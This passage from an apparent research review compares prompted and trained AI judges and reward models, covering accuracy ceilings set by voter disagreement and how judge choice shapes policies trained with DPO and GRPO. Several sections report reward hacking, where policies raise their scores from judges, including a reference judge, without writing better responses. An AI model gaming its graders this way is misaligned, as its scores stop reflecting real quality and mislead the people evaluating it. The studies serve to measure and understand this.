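This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because nobody tested the untrained Qwen3.5-9B as a judge, and the Gemini model is a different and probably larger model. The reward model also had a disadvantage that it would have in practice: its training votes were older than the test votes and concerned pages made by weaker models.

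In a separate study of 3,327 pairs of games, better recordings helped more than a bigger judge did. Reward models of 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 70.2% and 71.4% with code and video, and both lost 2.7 points when a weaker agent made the test recordings. For a 9-billion-parameter model without code, most of what the video added was visible in the first second of play. That model scored 64.4% with the opening image alone, 67.8% with the first four frames and 69.3% with all 26 frames.

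*Interaction-as-a-Judge* doesn't report how accuracy changes with the number of training votes. A rough indication comes from Arena, which trained a reward model for text on millions of votes and says it predicts users' preferences 8 to 10% more accurately than prompted Gemini 3 and GPT-5 judges. That is a larger advantage than training on 20,160 votes gave on web pages, but the tasks and models differ, and Arena is describing its own product. Arena also warns that users' expectations change over time, so a model trained on their votes needs regular updates.

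### How far disagreement limits a judge

No judge can match every vote if people disagree. If 75% of an audience prefers page A to page B, and the label is the vote of one person chosen at random, a perfect judge of the audience's taste picks A and matches the label 75% of the time.

Two people chosen at random from this audience agree less often than that, 62.5% of the time (0.75² for both preferring A, plus 0.25² for both preferring B). A judge's accuracy at predicting people's choices can therefore be higher than the rate at which people agree with one another.

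It does set limits on that ceiling. If two random people agree on a share a of pairs, the best possible accuracy against single votes lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% and 66% for two well-known collections. The best possible judge would score between 63% and 75% on the first and between 66% and 78% on the second. It would reach the upper limit if the audience divided in the same proportion on every pair, and only the lower limit if the audience was unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. These limits assume that there are no ties and that the voters resemble the people whose agreement was measured.

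The best evidence on web pages contradicts that second assumption. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge 100 pairs from an earlier collection of Arena votes. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with each other on 91.3% of pairs but with the original users on only 77.4%. That 77.4% is not a strict ceiling for the reward model, because the experts are a somewhat different audience from the users, and with so few pairs its standard error is at least 4 points. Still, the reward model's 70.8% looks much better compared with 77.4% than with 100%.

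Disagreement between experts doesn't explain every error. Li, Zheng and colleagues also relabelled 654 pairs using detailed checklists, which raised agreement between experts to about 90%. On these labels, the best prompted model, GPT-4.1, scored 70.3%, while people scored 84.6%. The models often made two kinds of error that better judges could avoid. They failed to recognise that two pages achieved the same thing in different ways, and they failed to tell from the code whether a feature worked.

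The ceiling on LitBench is harder to estimate because each label combines many votes. Some labels must be close to arbitrary. If readers liked two stories equally and 24 independent upvotes were divided between them at random, the split would be 14 to 10 or wider 54% of the time, and 14 to 10 is enough for a pair to enter the dataset. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 LitBench pairs and reached 79%, compared with 78% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The small difference could mean that both are near the ceiling, although the larger model was trained on fewer pairs and tested on different ones.

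For WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better. When no annotator scores the two responses equally, at least two of the three must agree, so this rule excludes less disagreement than it seems to. They also required the scores to differ by at least one point. They don't report how often annotators agreed, so the ceiling on a judge's accuracy is unknown.

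The low ceiling on how accurately a judge can predict single votes matters less when ranking models, because random disagreement averages out over many comparisons. Arena used its reward model in place of voters to rank models released after its training data ended, in April 2026. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from human votes. When two models' true scores were more than 10 points apart on Arena's scale, the reward model picked the better one over 90% of the time. Errors in the taste a judge has learned do not average out, because they push every comparison in the same direction.

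## Training a policy against each kind of judge

The accuracies so far were measured on fixed sets of responses. When a judge supplies training rewards, the responses keep changing because the policy adjusts them to score higher. A judge that is more accurate on a fixed set may therefore not be the better one to train with.

Two 2026 studies trained policies against both untrained and trained judges. The policies trained against trained judges mostly scored higher, but the model that scored them had also labelled those judges' training data.

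### Stories rated by a learned reference

Raychev and colleagues needed to compare large numbers of new stories, so they used the Qwen3-32B judge they had fine-tuned on LitBench. This reference judge names the better story without reasoning and agrees with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels. They fine-tuned answer-only judges to give just the verdict, and used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train reasoning judges, which wrote out their reasoning first and received a reward when their verdict matched the label.

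Each judge then trained policies by online DPO. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas the online version takes new pairs from the current policy at every step:

1. The policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts.
2. The judge compares the two stories in both orders.
3. The program discards a pair if the two verdicts cancel out.
4. DPO updates the policy on the remaining pairs.

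Every ten steps, the policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts. The reference judge compared stories from different training stages and runs, and a Bradley-Terry fit turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. A policy rated d points above another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of comparisons, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 85% for 300.

The main comparison of untrained and trained judges used a judge and a policy with 4 billion parameters each. Training had raised the reasoning judge's agreement with the reference from 60.0% to 83.2%.

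| Judge | Policy's peak rating | Rating at step 450 | Rating at step 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, untrained | 476 | – | – |
| Answer-only, trained | 961 | – | – |
| Reasoning, untrained | 542 | 414 | 542 |
| Reasoning, trained | 803 | 577 | 501 |

With answer-only judges, the trained judge's policy scored higher than the prompted judge's throughout. Its peak was 485 points higher, which implies that the reference would prefer its story about 94% of the time.

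With reasoning judges, the policy trained against the trained judge was clearly better at the peak, but it then got worse. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 501, while its rating from the judge training it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions can be compared. By step 460, the policy trained against the untrained judge was 41 points ahead.

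That late lead is weak evidence for the untrained judge. Its policy was 163 points behind ten steps earlier, and when a rating can rise by 128 points in ten steps, a 41-point difference is too small to show which judge is better. Raychev and colleagues also report only one training run for each combination. The more reliable finding is that the trained reasoning judge's advantage depended heavily on when training stopped.

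The choice of reference is a larger problem, because only the trained judges had learned from the reference's labels. A policy trained against a judge that imitates the reference should get high ratings from the reference, whether or not readers would agree. The 79% agreement with votes was measured on stories written by people, and no people rated the policies' stories. A high rating also didn't require variety. In one combination, 94% of the stories from the answer-only judge's best policy began with the same line.

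### Higher agreement, lower ratings

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than the answer-only judges. But training against the answer-only judges produced a higher peak rating in seven of the eight matched combinations of judge size and policy size. Their average advantage across all eight was 126 points. The exception was a combination with the smallest policy, which had 0.6 billion parameters.

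Raychev and colleagues point out that the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself was harmful. The reference was also an answer-only Qwen3 model trained by fine-tuning, like the judges that did better.

A check with a second judge gives some reason to suspect that this resemblance mattered. Qwen3-235B compared stories from the best policies trained against each kind of judge and preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 pairs, which Raychev and colleagues call inconclusive. The reference's ratings for the same policies imply about 60 wins out of 80. The check therefore leaves open which kind of judge is better, but it suggests that the reference's ratings exaggerated the gap. Some exaggeration is expected anyway, because those ratings were also used to pick each policy's best checkpoint. No one ran a similar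 check on the comparison between trained and untrained judges.

A more accurate version of the same judge can also lead to a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy:

| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference | 59.7% | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% | 71.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

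The version of the judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the one with 82.3%. The paper shows the policies' ratings only as smoothed curves, so the size of the difference is unclear. With only one run per version, this is a single example of a more accurate judge producing a worse policy, and developers can't use it to decide when to stop training a judge.

The mathematics of DPO shows how this can happen. For a pair of stories, let Δ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one since training began. The loss is −ln sigmoid(βΔ) if the judge labels the pair correctly and −ln sigmoid(−βΔ) if it doesn't, where β is a constant. The gradients of these two losses, which determine how the policy's weights change, differ by

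β∇Δ

The size and direction of ∇Δ vary from pair to pair, so two judges that are each wrong on 17% of pairs can push a policy in quite different directions if they get different pairs wrong. The judges can also differ in which pairs pass the check in both orders. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but didn't measure it.

Larger judges generally trained better policies. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating rose from 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge to 1,549 with an 8-billion one and 1,719 with a 14-billion one. These ratings come from a different set of comparisons, so they can't be compared with the 961 above. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one, at 1,507 against 1,451. All the judges and policies were Qwen3 models, and other model families might behave differently.

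### An untrained judge in general chat

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses a similar design for general requests. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on about 164,000 of these scores, and policies were then trained against those judges with GRPO.

As a baseline, the researchers also used the original Qwen3-4B as a judge, with reasoning but no training for judging. The policies quickly earned higher scores from Qwen3-4B, but their scores from the reference rose only a little. When Qwen3-4B was first trained on the reference's judgments, the resulting policies scored very highly with the reference. However, policies in this study also learned to get high scores from judges, including the reference, without giving better responses. The high scores therefore don't show that the trained judge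 produced better policies, although the small gain with the untrained judge is still a poor result.

Agreement with the reference again did not predict the outcome. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Trained judge | Agreement | Reference's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
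| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the reference, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The first judge had the highest agreement of the three, and the other two were less than a point apart. Only the judge in the last row had learned to imitate the reference's reasoning.

In this study reasoning judges did better, whereas in the story experiment answer-only judges did. But in both studies, the judges that did better were those trained to work most like the reference. A simple explanation is that a reference gives high scores to policies trained by judges that resemble it. Neither study tested this directly. A test would need people, or a reference that wasn't used to train the judges, to compare the policies.

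The accuracy of scalar reward models is also only loosely related to how well they train a policy. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 chat prompts, using three Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained on the same preference data but built on different backbones. The reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B is 11 points more accurate on RM-Bench than the one built on Qwen3-4B. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, the policy trained with the Llama-based model won 61.2% of comparisons, compared with 53.5% for the policy trained with the Qwen-based one. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it did slightly worse, winning 79.4% compared with 81.3%. Both policies improved much from the starting win rates of 4.3% on AlpacaEval and 26.5% on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues didn't test a prompted judge as the source of rewards.

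### Judges that check written criteria

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, used only untrained judges, and those judges had a narrower task. Each prompt, on a medical, legal or financial question, came with its own list of written criteria. The judge decided whether the response met each criterion. If criterion j has weight w(j), and v(j) is 1 when the judge says the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward on the medical questions is

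r = Σ w(j)v(j) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a question about fainting has three criteria: the response recommends seeing a doctor (+10), asks about medication (+5), and states a wrong dose (−5). A response that meets the first and third earns (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33.

Three large models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as references for checking the judges' verdicts on a fixed set of responses and for scoring the finished policies. None of them labeled training data for any judge, so no judge had the built-in advantage that trained judges had in the other two studies.

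These are results for eight of the twelve judges on hard questions from HealthBench, the medical set:

| Judge, prompted | Agreement with the references | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B | 76% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
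| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training of the policy | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Agreement with the references can roughly identify very poor judges. LFM2 24B's verdicts were close to random, and training against it ruined the smallest policy. Above that level, agreement does little to predict how the trained policies rank. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed with the references 16 points less often than GPT-OSS-20B did, but the 8-billion-parameter policy trained against it scored about the same.

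The strangest result came from Qwen3-8B, whose agreement was respectable, yet every policy trained with it as the judge ended below its starting point. It was judging its own responses when the 8-billion-parameter policy was trained, but that can't fully explain the result because the smaller policies failed too. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause.

This judge strongly affects how useful agreement appears. When Plesner and colleagues excluded it, accuracy alone accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores due to the choice of judge. When they included it and looked only at 8-billion-parameter policies, no measure accounted for more than 10% of that variation.

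The written criteria probably explain much of why moderately accurate judges worked so well. Their writers had already decided what a good answer contains, so the judge didn't have to supply that knowledge or taste. Each response also has 11 to 18 criteria on average, so one wrong verdict usually changes the reward only a little. If a judge is equally lenient towards all eight responses to a prompt, the extra reward cancels out in GRPO. A prompted judge choosing the better of two stories has none of these advantages.

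Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Across all three fields, policies trained with Gemma scored on average only 0.01 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. But Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy with Opus. Their results show that a cheap prompted judge can be enough when good criteria exist, but they tested no judge trained for this task, so training one might still help.

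### When a less accurate format trains a better policy

A judge's output format affects training independently of the judge's accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two prompted judges grade responses against written criteria, using either "True" or "False" answers or ratings from 0 to 10. They used each format to train two small policies on medical and scientific questions, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results.

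With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than True/False verdicts in all four settings. But training with ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, probably because ratings resulted in fewer ties.

GRPO can't learn a preference between responses with equal rewards. If eight responses to a prompt earn 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and training treats the first six responses as equally good. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field. Pairwise accuracy with half credit for ties would hide this problem, because it scores a tie the same as a coin toss, even though the policy can't learn from a tie which response is better.

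With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ratings won only three of eight comparisons. Overall, they won 10 of 16, and they would do at least that well 23% of the time if each comparison were a fair coin flip. Many of the differences were also smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

Zhang and colleagues found two other effects of the prompt:

- **All criteria at once.** Checking every criterion in a single call saves computation, but it lowered the judges' accuracy in seven of eight settings and increased ties. It gave the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons.
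- **Verdict before explanation.** Asking for a verdict and then an explanation gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it never did worse than asking for the verdict alone. This model has no private reasoning, and an explanation written afterwards can't change the verdict before it, so any real benefit must come from the wording of the prompt.

### Which mistakes a policy learns

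An accuracy figure counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes affect a policy's behaviour far beyond the examples where they occur. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined this in 814 training runs. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Most of the judges were prompted models of similar size, whose verdicts were taken from the probability they assigned to "Yes".

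A judge's isolated mistakes mostly affected only the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the policy had memorised the wrong answers one at a time.

A judge's mistakes about one kind of question can spread to the policy's answers to other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly. A strict Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, Llama refused 98% of the other questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. Training hadn't erased the answers, since Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused when the researchers blocked the words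 "I don't know".

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the verdicts of a less strict version of the judge and changed only the 12 in question. Llama refused 5% of the new questions about former-state capitals when all 12 answers were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Counting one answer per training question, 12 wrong verdicts would lower a judge's accuracy by just 1.6 points. A majority vote of five judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges tended to doubt the same answers.

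In Yue and Vance's comparison, the most accurate graders had a surprisingly small advantage over a method that uses neither a judge nor labels. The method samples 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy and, if at least 20 agree, treats the common answer as correct. If fewer agree, it rewards only "I don't know". On new questions, policies trained this way scored on average 0.2 points lower than policies trained with the real answers, on a 100-point scale. Policies trained with a much stronger prompted judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 2.0 points higher than those trained with this method.

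On one of the six combinations of model and dataset, Qwen2.5-7B was so overconfident that the vote rewarded many wrong answers, and the policy ended 3.4 points behind the one trained with real answers. Requiring 27 matching answers instead of 20 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires a small labelled sample.
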